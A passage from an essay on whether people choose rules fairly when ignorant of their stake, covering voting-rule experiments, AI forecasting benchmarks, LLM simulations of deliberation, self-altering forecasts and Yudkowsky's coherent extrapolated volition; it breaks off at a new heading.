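People who knew their group mostly chose whichever system favoured it. In one set of choices, the groups had 17, 15, 7, 5 and 5 members. A member of one of the groups of five would get the result she wanted 53 per cent of the time under the proportional system, 59 per cent under Penrose's and 66 per cent under the system with no principle behind it. People in that group preferred the unprincipled system to Penrose's, and Penrose's to the proportional system. People in the largest group mostly rejected the unprincipled system, which would have reduced their power. Across all the sets of choices, informed and uninformed people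 differed significantly in ten of twelve comparisons. Weber's *Choosing the rules* (2020), the published version of the study, reports the same pattern.

A member of that small group still chose as a party leader would, although very little money was at stake. Moving from the proportional system to the unprincipled one was worth about €1.56 to her, and there was about one chance in 55 that the computer would use any of her choices. The task was also hard, and 81 of the 223 participants said afterwards that they had chosen more or less at random. Their answers probably make self-interest among the informed and principle among the uninformed look weaker than they were.

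### Plurality rule against approval voting

Bol, Blais and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing an Electoral Rule*, ran an experiment closer to a real election. They held 12 sessions of 21 people each (252 in all) in Britain and France. Each person had a position on a scale from 0 to 20, and candidates stood at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. After each election, each voter earned nine points minus her distance from the winner, with a minimum of zero.

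The voters held four elections under plurality rule and four under approval voting, in which each voter can approve as many candidates as she likes and the candidate with the most approvals wins. They then chose a rule for two further elections with new positions, knowing their new position when they made one choice but not the other.

The central candidate won most elections under both rules, but the candidates at 5 and 15 won slightly more often under approval voting (38 per cent of the time) than under plurality rule (35 per cent). This spread the points a little more widely. Over four elections, an average of 19 of the 21 people scored any points under approval voting, compared with 17.6 under plurality rule. The average score was the same under both rules, so someone who did not know her position had no financial reason to prefer either.

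Participants chose approval voting 60 per cent of the time when they knew their position and 62 per cent of the time when they didn't. Although these totals are similar, 30 per cent of people chose different rules in the two conditions. Bol and colleagues therefore estimated how each person's stake and values affected their choice. They measured values with survey questions about equality, such as whether the country would have fewer problems if it treated people more equally.

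| Change in the chance of choosing approval voting | Position unknown | Position known |
|---|---|---|
| For each extra point that approval voting had earned for her position | +0.7 percentage points (p = 0.42) | +2.0 percentage points (p = 0.08) |
| For each step up a scale of egalitarian values from 0 to 8 | +4.3 percentage points (p = 0.04) | +2.2 percentage points (p = 0.06) |

(A p-value of 0.08 means that an effect at least this large would turn up by chance about eight times in a hundred if there were no real effect.)

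The researchers have described these results in two ways. In an earlier conference abstract, *People's Favorite Electoral Rule Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, they reported that people favoured the rule that served their interests when they knew their position, and the rule that fitted their values when they didn't. In the published paper, they stressed that values mattered in both conditions. The estimates fit the abstract's account better, because self-interest had a larger effect on informed people and values had a larger effect on uninformed people. But neither difference between the conditions was statistically significant, so the data don't rule out either description.

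Self-interest may have looked weak because voters had so little to gain by acting on it. A voter in the centre earned nine points when the central candidate won and four when the candidate at 5 or 15 won. Averaged over all sessions, approval voting would have reduced her earnings by only about 0.15 points per election.

Bol and colleagues also found that egalitarians preferred approval voting only in sessions where it had spread the points more evenly. Where the two rules had been equally egalitarian, values made no difference. So the egalitarians were judging approval voting by its expected results, not by its own features, such as the freedom to support several candidates. The self-interested voters also judged it by expected results, but the egalitarians cared about everyone's results. They would presumably have stopped supporting approval voting if they had expected it to produce large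 inequalities. People can therefore be impartial and still choose a procedure for its expected outcome.

### Informed people who chose against their own interest

In *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms*, Engelmann and Grüner (2017) studied only people who already knew what they would gain or lose from a project, and many of them turned down the rule that was best for them. Groups of five had to accept or reject the project, and each member chose how many votes, from one to five, it should need to pass. A selfish member who would gain should choose one, so that her own vote is enough, while one who would lose should choose five, which gives her a veto.

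In one treatment, 45 people faced gains and losses of between 10 cents and €7. Gains and losses were symmetrical, so majority rule, with a threshold of three, was best for the group. About a quarter of the choices were not selfish, but the proportion fell from 36 per cent for stakes of 10 to 50 cents to 17 per cent for stakes of €1 or more. When people had nothing to gain or lose, they chose majority rule in 22 of 45 cases.

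This could mean that people are fairer when fairness loses them little money, or that they take less care when mistakes lose them little. Another treatment, with 55 people, helps to distinguish these explanations. Each member had a one in five chance of gaining €14 from the project and otherwise lost €1. The group did best with a threshold of one, because a single winner gained more than four losers lost. A selfish loser would ask for a threshold of five, at the opposite end of the scale.

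The losers chose a threshold of five 56 per cent of the time and a threshold of one 19 per cent of the time. At least some of them seem to have knowingly given up their protection against a €1 loss so that somebody else could gain €14. If those who didn't choose five had been careless, most would probably have picked the neighbouring threshold of four, but only 6 per cent did. They don't seem to have confused the two ends of the scale either, since the winners made that mistake only once in 169 choices.

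People were more generous when choosing rules than when voting under them. In the treatment with symmetrical stakes, only 4 per cent of votes went against the voter's own interest, compared with a quarter of rule choices. Engelmann and Grüner suggest that people may see choosing a rule as a matter of principle, and that those who have chosen a generous rule may then feel free to vote selfishly. In support of the second suggestion, participants who stood to lose from the project voted for it 11 percentage points more often when the experimenters imposed majority rule than when participants had chosen it.

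Buchanan thought that people choose rules more fairly because they can't tell how a rule will affect them. In this experiment they could tell, and some chose fairly anyway. This did not clearly make the groups richer, though. Members of groups that chose their own threshold earned about 47 cents more per round than members of groups with compulsory majority rule, but the difference was far from statistically significant. (A programming error also made the computer apply the choice of the group member with the lowest identification number instead of drawing one at random. Participants didn't know these numbers, and the researchers found little sign that the error had affected what they chose.)

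### Loyalty to majority voting

Some people prefer majority voting even when it works against them. In *Procedural Preferences, Self-Interest, and Communication*, Harms, Landwehr and colleagues (2020) report an experiment in which the members of each three-person group received different sums of money and decided whether to keep them or pool them and share equally. Before making that decision, each member chose between a majority vote and letting a randomly selected member decide.

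Suppose three members have €4, €6 and €14. An equal split would give them €8 each. The two poorer members can be sure of winning a majority vote, so they should ask for one if they are self-interested. The richest would then end up with €8. If a random member decides instead, she has a one in three chance of keeping her €14 and can expect €10 on average, so she should prefer a random choice.

Harms and colleagues found that more people made the selfish choice when everyone knew all three sums than when people knew only their own and so could not be sure which side would win a vote. But a substantial share preferred majority voting whatever their interest, and support for it was highest when members could also talk in an online chat.

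A majority vote always favours two of the three members if nobody has exactly the average sum. High overall support for it is therefore no sign of fairness, and only the choices of the member who will be outvoted are informative. The effect of the chat is also ambiguous, because talking may have reminded this member of democratic norms or let the other two pressure her. Both could happen in a real constitutional convention, but neither can happen in most of these experiments, where members choose silently and anonymously.

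### How well people choose when they don't know their stake

A person who doesn't know her own stake has no reason to favour herself, but she can still pick a bad rule. In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms* (2020), Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues gave 130 people in Nuremberg 21 sets of possible gains and losses. For each set, participants chose how many votes out of five a project should need to pass, before learning whether they would gain or lose from it.

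In one set, winners gained €1.50 and losers lost €4, so the best threshold was four votes. Participants generally adjusted the threshold in the right direction, requiring more votes when losses were large compared with gains, but they chose the best threshold only 34 per cent of the time.

If everyone had voted in line with their interests, the best thresholds would have earned a group €3.11 on average. The thresholds that people chose would have earned €1.97, or 63 per cent of that, and using majority rule every time would have earned €1.82. Some people gave a minority too little protection and others too much. The most costly mistake was protecting the wrong side, for example by letting a few people with small gains impose large losses on the rest. This mistake accounted for 16 per cent of choices and 59 per cent of the lost money.

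Participants also responded to a forecast that they should have ignored. The best threshold depends on the size of the gains and losses, not on their likelihood. When everyone would either gain or lose €2.50, majority rule (three of five votes) was always best. Yet people asked for 3.7 votes on average when losing was twice as likely as winning, and for 2.4 when winning was twice as likely. All five members had the same odds, so the forecast led them to choose worse rules without giving them conflicting interests.

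In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) tested Buchanan and Tullock's theory that people weigh the harm from decisions they dislike against the effort of reaching agreement. They put students at an American university into 17 groups of five. In each of nine rounds, a group had to agree on a point on a grid. Each member started with $30 and lost money for every unit between the group's point and her ideal point. The group also paid a fee for each vote it collected. Before seeing anyone's ideal point, the members decided how many votes an agreement would need.

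Members asked for 2.2 votes on average when distance was cheap and votes cost $2, and for 3.7 when distance was expensive and votes cost 50 cents. Both results fit the theory, but the effect of distance depended on the cost of votes. With votes at $2, members asked for 2.2 to 2.3 however much distance cost. They asked for more votes to protect themselves only when votes cost 50 cents.

No group chose unanimity, and in most rounds the average member asked for less than a majority. Groups that required fewer votes also earned more, although they had chosen their own rules and may have differed in other ways. Hoffer and Niederjohn didn't run a version in which people knew their ideal points first. A member whose ideal point lay far from everyone else's would presumably have asked for a veto.

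### Whether a choice made in ignorance lasts

The experiments so far compare what people choose with and without information about their own stake. People who endorse a rule in advance must also still endorse it after they learn that information. Laura Weidinger and colleagues examined this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), which reports five studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant played a tree-harvesting game with three computer players, in which some players had fields full of trees and others had sparse ones. The participant chose the principle that an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. The assistant could try to maximise the group's total harvest, which meant mostly helping players who already had good fields, or it could give priority to the worst-off.

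Participants who did not know which field they would have chose to prioritize the worst-off more often than those who did. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained this. When the researchers asked participants to explain their choice, those who had not known their field were also more likely to bring up fairness on their own.

Later, participants chose again in a round where everyone knew how the assistant would affect them and where changing their minds could benefit them. Those who had first chosen in ignorance were more likely to stay with their original principle. They may have come to see the matter from everyone's point of view, or they may just have disliked contradicting themselves. Either motive could help an endorsement last if people make it before they learn their stake. But people who see a forecast before they have endorsed a procedure have no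 earlier choice to stick to.

### Citizens and electoral reform

Citizens increasingly vote on electoral systems in referendums, and most of them know which party they want to win, whereas participants in a laboratory have no party to favour. Bol and colleagues cite several surveys suggesting that citizens' values partly explain which electoral rules they support, even after allowing for what they stand to gain. But nobody assigned those citizens their values or interests at random, so the surveys have the same weakness as the studies of parties.

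Survey experiments can vary what a reform would do for someone's party. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates. Some candidates held undemocratic positions, such as backing a district map that would give their party extra seats despite a fall in the polls. Candidates who held such a position lost about 12 per cent of the vote on average. They lost much less in more realistic match-ups, where voters had to abandon their party or its policies to punish them. Respondents chose between candidates, not maps, so some who stayed loyal may still have disliked the map. Missouri's voters, by contrast, could reject a Republican map in 2026 without voting for a Democrat.

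Citizens' assemblies on electoral reform have given more encouraging results. In Canada and the Netherlands, ordinary citizens spent months studying and discussing electoral systems. Patrick Fournier and colleagues concluded in *When Citizens Decide* (2011) that members seemed "completely unmoved by their personal partisan inclinations". But the members had agreed to give up many weekends, so they may have cared more than most people about getting it right. Bol and colleagues also point to a study with a less optimistic conclusion.

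### How much of the choice self-interest explains

The two Mannheim experiments give the clearest figures for how often informed people choose the rule that is best for themselves.

| People who know their stake | Share choosing the rule best for themselves |
|---|---|
| Hoffmann and Renes: would lose €1 to €7, and can choose to reject the project outright | 85% to 98% |
| Engelmann and Grüner: would gain or lose €1 to €7 | 83% |
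| Engelmann and Grüner: would gain or lose 10 to 50 cents | 64% |
| Engelmann and Grüner: would lose €1 while others might gain €14 | 56% |

Some departures from the selfish rule are probably mistakes rather than attempts to be fair. In the treatment with the €14 prize, a threshold of one was best for both the winners and the group, but 12 per cent of the winners' choices were for something else. If losers made mistakes at least as often, at most about a third of them were deliberately giving something up. A reasonable estimate is that between a twentieth and a third of informed people knowingly pass up the rule that would suit them best. The higher figure applies when fairness costs them very little and helps others a lot.

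One reason the studies differ is the way they present the selfish option. In Hoffmann and Renes's experiment, a loser could choose outright rejection, which is hardly a procedure. In Engelmann and Grüner's, she had to ask for a threshold of five (unanimity) and then vote no. The result is the same, but asking for unanimity looks more like choosing a rule, and people may apply higher standards to it. A scale of five thresholds, unlike a choice between two rules, also lets someone compromise between her own interest and the group's.

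How much a fair-minded minority can achieve depends on how the group chooses its rules. Suppose three people each have an even chance of losing from a project, and a new rule needs everyone's consent. If 90 per cent of those who foresee a loss refuse, each person has a 45 per cent chance of refusing, and all three will agree only about one time in six. If 56 per cent refuse, all three will agree a little more than one time in three. Requiring unanimity therefore makes it easy for a few self-interested people to block a rule that everyone would have accepted before learning their own stakes, even though in Buchanan and Tullock's theory it protects people from a self-interested majority.

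The estimate may be too generous for real politics. Engelmann and Grüner's participants became more selfish as their stakes rose from a few cents to a few euros, and nobody has tested how they would choose if a career or a family home were at stake. Most participants were also students, who may be more used to such puzzles than other people. But they chose anonymously and in silence, whereas politicians have to defend their choices in public. That might make politicians fairer, or only better at hiding their reasons.

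Participants in the experiments also knew either nothing about their own stake or exactly what it was, whereas an actual forecast might give someone a 70 per cent chance of losing. By the earlier arithmetic, such a forecast should be enough to turn a purely selfish person against a coin toss or a majority vote. It is not known whether it would have the same effect on someone who is partly fair-minded. She might accept the procedure because the outcome is still uncertain, or she might find it easier to refuse because she can tell herself that she isn't sure to gain by refusing.

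## Measured forecasting: what AI can predict, and whether a conclusion of moral reflection can be predicted

Participants in the experiments could trust what they were told about their stakes, because the experimenters had set them. The trustees choosing a panel to think about fish would have to rely on a forecaster. The forecaster would not need to be right every time, since even a fairly unreliable prediction could turn Omar against the toss. But the trustees would want to know how often it had been right before, and on what kinds of question.

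### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which AI systems estimate the probability of future events. As Epoch AI points out, no model can have read the answers during training, because nobody knows them yet. Half the 500 questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, and the rest are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

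The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of probability forecasts, so lower is better. If a system gives an event an 80 per cent chance and the event happens, the error is 0.2 and the squared error is 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.64. ForecastBench takes the square root of the Brier score, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100. Perfect foresight then scores 100, and always answering 50 per cent scores 50.

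Entrants answer different questions, so ForecastBench also adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it compares each forecast with the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) works through the calculation for a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. On their 57 market questions with known answers, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so they beat the market by 0.0173. ForecastBench subtracts this margin from the market's average score over all its questions, 0.0769, which leaves 0.0596. The square root is 0.244, so the superforecasters score 75.6.

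### The claim of parity and the dispute over it

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was Cassi AI's. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41 per cent of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, and the institute said only that parity was likely.

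Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all came from a single exercise in July 2024. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result. The superforecasters in that exercise worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although superforecasters usually do better in teams. AI developers then had two more years to improve their systems. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

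Good Judgment also complained that some models more or less copy the market price. ForecastBench shows entrants the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and the model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calculated that an entrant who submitted the market price as its forecast would score about 70.9 on market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse. After correcting for the 527 tests, Dominus found none that did significantly better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so a system that copied the price had no unfair advantage over them, but copying makes a high score less impressive. The institute's own basic models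 typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50 per cent, and 68.1 with it.

The better systems can search the web and would probably lose less accuracy without a market price to start from. But the trustees' forecaster would have no such price, because nobody is betting on what their panel will conclude.

### Newer head-to-head results

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments that avoid some of these problems. A team of ten professional forecasters answers the same questions as the ten best AI bots during the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. To score a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A negative average means the professionals did better.

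| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for the actual result, compared with the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | about 11% lower |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | about 9% lower |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | about 16% lower |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | about 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | about 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about 0.3% lower |

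The gap in the summer result, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

The best AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months, but nobody has shown that they are much better. In a prediction quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect that AI will never be much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because trained people are already close to the limit set by chance. Parity is consistent with their prediction, but also with AI passing the human level as it continues to improve.

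AI may matter more for its speed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. He is a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier he had thought AI couldn't compete. The trustees could therefore ask a model about hundreds of possible panels, which would be far too expensive with human forecasters.

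### Forecasts about a choice not yet made

The trustees need to know what each panel would conclude if they chose it. Forecasters call this a conditional forecast, and AI seems to be worse at it than at predicting what will happen, which is what most tournament questions test. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and were preparing a better test.

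Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose trustees who care about fish are more likely to choose the panel of philosophers, and also more likely to give it reading that favours fish. A forecaster could then correctly predict that a panel of philosophers, if chosen, will side with the fish, even though the reading would cause that conclusion and a panel drawn by lot would reach it from the same reading. To choose well, the trustees need to know what difference the philosophers themselves would make. The institute is studying forecasts of this kind with a computer strategy game because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with a two-year panel.

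Forecasters have also predicted AI's progress badly. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI has since solved one. The trustees' panel will question an AI adviser for two years, so the panel's conclusion may depend on how much advisers improve in that time.

### Predicting surveys and experiments

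Researchers have tested whether language models can predict human opinions, which is closer to what the trustees need. A common method is to have a model play many different people and count the answers it gives as each.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave six models descriptions of 640 fictional Koreans and had the models answer eight policy questions as each of them. Each question offered two positions, such as putting the environment or economic growth first. The models' results differed from those of national surveys by 23 to 31 percentage points. One model, GPT-6-sol, had every character choose flexible working hours over higher parental-leave benefits, whereas real Koreans split 61 to 39.

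These results are poor. Real opinion was fairly evenly divided on most of the questions, so guessing 50 per cent every time would have been wrong by only about 9 points on average. GPT-6-sol also did no better when given a character's full life story than when given only their age, sex, education and region.

Models do better at predicting how an experiment will change people's answers. In a 2024 draft of *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (published in *Nature* in 2026), Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the effects measured in 70 American survey experiments. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested a system that correctly predicted 78 per cent of 276 experiments from the economics literature, all carried out in everyday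 settings rather than laboratories. They found that experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas could be much harder to predict. A panel on the moral importance of fish would be discussing an ethical dilemma, so its conclusion may be harder to predict too.

Predicting the direction of a change is also easier than predicting its size. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated three foreign-policy experiments, some of them on groups. The simulated participants moved in the same direction as the real ones, but the size of the shift could be wrong. That size matters a lot to the trustees. If 60 per cent of a panel sides with the fish at first, an argument that adds 3 points leaves the fish's side short of the two-thirds it needs, while one that adds 8 points gives it enough votes to decide the foundation's spending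 for twenty years.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, a 2026 paper, warns against trusting a simulation because its answers look human. A model can produce a lifelike spread of answers and still mispredict what would change them.

### Predicting how a group will change its mind

In 2017 South Korea had to decide whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The government convened a panel of citizens, who studied the arguments and then met for three days. Jang and colleagues tried to reproduce the panel with 498 simulated members per model, giving them the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real people who had answered the first survey. The simulated members read summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six.

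| Stage | Real panel in favour of resuming construction | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before receiving information | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After studying the arguments | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

The figures exclude people who had not chosen a side. The real panel recommended finishing the reactors, while all six simulations ended with a majority for stopping. A forecast that discussion would change nothing would have been almost exactly right.

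When asked directly, without playing a character, all six models correctly said that the panel had recommended resuming construction, so ignorance of the result does not explain their failure. The simulated members also changed their minds for the wrong reasons. When Jang and colleagues let each member see only its own earlier remarks, with nobody to debate, most reached much the same views as they had with debate.

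This test measured simulation, but a good forecaster might instead look up how far opinion moved in earlier panels and adjust the first survey's results to match. The models also ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, though that may not be the main problem. In Shao (2026), *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, groups of models repeated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, starting from each person's real first answer. The models reached full agreement more often than people did, by 34 percentage points in ordinary chat mode and by 44 points with reasoning turned on.

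Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, found a different mismatch when groups of five models discussed 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered. The models started with about a third of the variety of opinion found among people. Their views then moved further apart during discussion, whereas views in human assemblies usually move closer together. Models agreed too much on a puzzle with a right answer but failed to converge on political questions without one. Because these errors go in opposite directions, they are harder to correct for in a forecast than an error that always goes the same way.

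Real discussions are also hard to predict because much depends on what people happen to say. *Beyond Polarization*, a 2026 analysis of three large deliberative polls, found that members often changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting together. The support people voiced in a discussion strongly predicted how opinions changed, especially when they gave good reasons. A forecaster can't know before the meeting who will speak up. The effects of who speaks may average out over a hundred small groups, but the trustees will have one panel of fifty.

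### No finished cases to score

All these tests compare a prediction with something that later happened, and researchers try hard to keep the comparison fair. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026), for example, uses 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after training had ended for all the models, so that none could have memorised the answers.

Nobody can do the same for a long process of moral reflection, because no society has completed one. The trustees could eventually check a forecast about their panel, but only after the vote had decided their spending. If a procedure is meant to run for centuries, or to work out what people would think under conditions that will never exist, nobody will check the forecast against the result.

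The trustees could test a forecaster on shorter deliberations. They could use the many existing results from deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies, and they could also pay for twenty weekend panels on fish and count how many conclusions the forecaster predicted correctly. If it got 18 right, they would have good reason to trust its prediction for another weekend panel, but less reason to trust its prediction for a panel that meets for two years. An argument that few people accept in a weekend might persuade most of them after a year, and the weekend panels would not show this.

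### Whether a forecast can be shorter than the reflection

People can often predict how a process will end without following it step by step. Anyone can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. Similarly, a forecaster might predict that the philosophers on a list will side with the fish because most of them have already written in defence of animals.

This works less well if the panel's conclusion depends on an argument that nobody has thought of yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict future knowledge, because predicting a discovery in full would mean already having made it. If a forecaster could write out the argument that will change the panel's mind in the second year, the trustees could have that argument on the first day.

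Popper's argument applies more to predicting the reasoning than to predicting the conclusion. Many mathematicians expected Fermat's Last Theorem to be true long before anyone proved it, but they had other evidence, such as proofs for many particular cases. A forecaster who expects an unknown argument to favour the fish needs similar evidence, perhaps that people who study the question for longer tend to give fish more weight.

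A forecaster with enough computing power could instead simulate the whole panel in detail, including the arguments its members would discover. Jang and colleagues show that current models are far from this. If a simulation were that faithful, its members would weigh the same reasons as the real panel and reach the same conclusion for those reasons. The trustees would then arguably have more than a forecast, because they would in effect have run the procedure before deciding whether to use it.

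### When there is no single answer to predict

A process can also be unpredictable because small accidents decide its outcome. Yudkowsky called this "spread" in his 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, using the term for cases in which what someone would come to want is random or impossible to work out. If someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, for example, no forecast that she will or won't want one can be reliable.

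The order in which people hear arguments could be one such accident. Suppose the panel will hear one speaker argue that suffering counts equally in any creature, and another argue that it counts for less in creatures with simpler minds. If members accept the first argument they hear and then reject whatever contradicts it, the order of the speakers decides the result. If the panel draws the order by lot, even a perfect forecaster can only give each conclusion a 50 per cent chance. If the trustees set the order, the forecaster can tell them which conclusion each order will produce, so they can choose the conclusion by choosing the order, like a member of Riker's committee who controls the order of voting.

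Real people are less stubborn than this, but order does affect them. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that the order of a series of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. These were quick answers to a questionnaire, and two years of discussion might erase such effects or compound them.

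The conclusions that groups of AI models reach may depend less on where the groups start. In the debates that Jang and colleagues ran with GPT-6-sol, groups ended close together on six of seven questions, whether they began unanimous for one position, unanimous for the other or evenly divided. They usually ended on the side the model had favoured in the survey. A reflection procedure carried out by AI might therefore be easier to predict than one carried out by people, because the trustees could find out beforehand which way the model leans. But another model might lean differently, so choosing the model could mean choosing the conclusion.

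Some philosophers doubt that there is always a fact about what a person would conclude after ideal reflection. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith imagines many improved versions of himself who have reflected in different ways and now disagree, and he sees nothing that must settle which he should listen to. Lukas Gloor similarly argues in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* (2022) that if several procedures someone considers equally good would lead her to different values, the values she is looking for are under-defined.

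A forecaster can still predict the result of a particular panel's vote once the trustees have fixed the panel's members, reading and timetable. But it can't predict "what careful reflection would conclude about fish" if different careful panels would conclude different things. It can only give the trustees a list of panels and their likely conclusions.

### Forecasts that change the result

People who hear a forecast of their own behaviour may change what they do, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. In 1954 Herbert Simon asked, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, whether anyone could publish an accurate election forecast if voters reacted to it. That year the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked the same question about social events in general in *The Predictability of Social Events*.

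Suppose 34 of the trustees' fifty panel members, or 68 per cent, would vote for the fish if they heard no forecast, which is just enough for a two-thirds majority. Suppose also that if someone announces a forecast, the share who vote for the fish will be 30 per cent plus half the announced share. If a forecaster announces 68 per cent, which would have been correct if kept private, only 64 per cent will vote for the fish and the proposal will fail.

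If the forecaster announced 80 per cent, 70 per cent would vote for the fish, and if it announced 40 per cent, 50 per cent would. The forecast is right only if the announced share *x* equals 0.3 + 0.5*x*, which is true only at 60 per cent. An accurate public forecast is therefore possible, but it predicts defeat for a proposal that would have passed without a published forecast.

Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani showed that an accurate announcement always exists if the result changes smoothly with the forecast. On a graph with the announced share along the bottom and the resulting share up the side, forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. At an announcement of 0 per cent the result can't be below the diagonal, and at 100 per cent it can't be above it. The line showing the result for each announcement runs from one side of the graph to the other without a break,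 so it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert later objected that real vote counts don't change smoothly, because they are whole numbers. For a panel of fifty that reacts mildly to forecasts, the best forecast may be off by only a vote or so. Finding the right announcement is also much harder than knowing that one exists, because the forecaster has to know how the panel would react to every forecast it might hear. If there have been no past cases, the forecaster can't learn this from them.

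There can also be more than one accurate forecast. Suppose members like to be on the winning side. If they hear a forecast of 40 per cent or less, 20 per cent of them will vote for the fish, and if they hear 60 per cent or more, 80 per cent will. Between those two forecasts, the vote rises in a straight line. Forecasts of 20, 50 and 80 per cent would all come true, but the proposal would pass only if the forecast were 80. A forecaster could therefore choose the result without ever publishing a false prediction.

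A panel can also make it impossible to announce an accurate forecast. Suppose its members resent being predictable and have agreed to do the opposite of any yes-or-no forecast they hear. If the forecaster announces that they will side with the fish, they will vote against the fish, and the opposite forecast would fail in the same way, however much the forecaster knows about them.

Giving a probability instead might not help. If the panel votes against the fish whenever it is told that the probability of its siding with them is 50 per cent or more, and for them otherwise, every probability is misleading. The panel's chance of siding with the fish might instead fall steadily from 100 per cent to 0 as the announced probability rises from 0 to 100 per cent. An announcement of 50 per cent would then be accurate, but it would not help the trustees choose.

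The forecaster could still seal its prediction in an envelope, and the prediction might well be right. The trustees could also read the forecast and keep it from the panel. But if the panel's members know that the trustees saw a forecast and then chose philosophers, they can probably guess what the forecast was.

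## Proposals for moral reflection that rely on nobody knowing the answer

The trustees could avoid much of their trouble by agreeing on a panel before anyone can forecast what it will decide. Some writers on advanced AI have recommended agreeing in the same way on procedures that would settle what a very powerful AI should do or who should benefit from it. Several of them say that people will find it easier to agree while nobody knows the result.

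### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known of these procedures is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred would give him box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known. An AI that understood Fred well enough could go further and work out what he would want if he had thought for longer, had become more like the person he wishes he were, and had spent more years growing up alongside other people.

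Under CEV, an AI would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive and act where they agreed. The strength of a wish would count as well as the number of people who had it, so a strong, settled wish among 10 per cent of people might cancel out a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. Where nobody could predict what people would want, the AI would leave the matter open. The AI would also ask what people would prefer to CEV, and replace itself with that.

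One of Yudkowsky's aims is to give people living today no motive to fight over the AI's starting design. If the programmers wrote in their own moral principles, anyone who rejected those principles would have a reason to stop them or build a rival AI first. Under CEV, the programmers would make choices about mathematics and software without mentioning Democrats, Republicans or who should own Alsace-Lorraine. Yudkowsky admits that these choices may still have enormous effects on the future, but he sees little point in fighting over effects that nobody can predict.

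He makes the point with a joke about random seeds, the numbers that programs use to start a series of random choices. One seed might lead to a future in which you rule Australia, but you don't know which one, so he offers to pick the seed by rolling thirteen six-sided dice and then to auction the dice on eBay. Thirteen dice can land in about 13 billion ways, enough to cover every seed of the length he gives as an example. If someone could work out where each seed led, people would have strong reasons to fight over the choice of seed and would want to inspect the dice.

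### Programmers of opposed faiths

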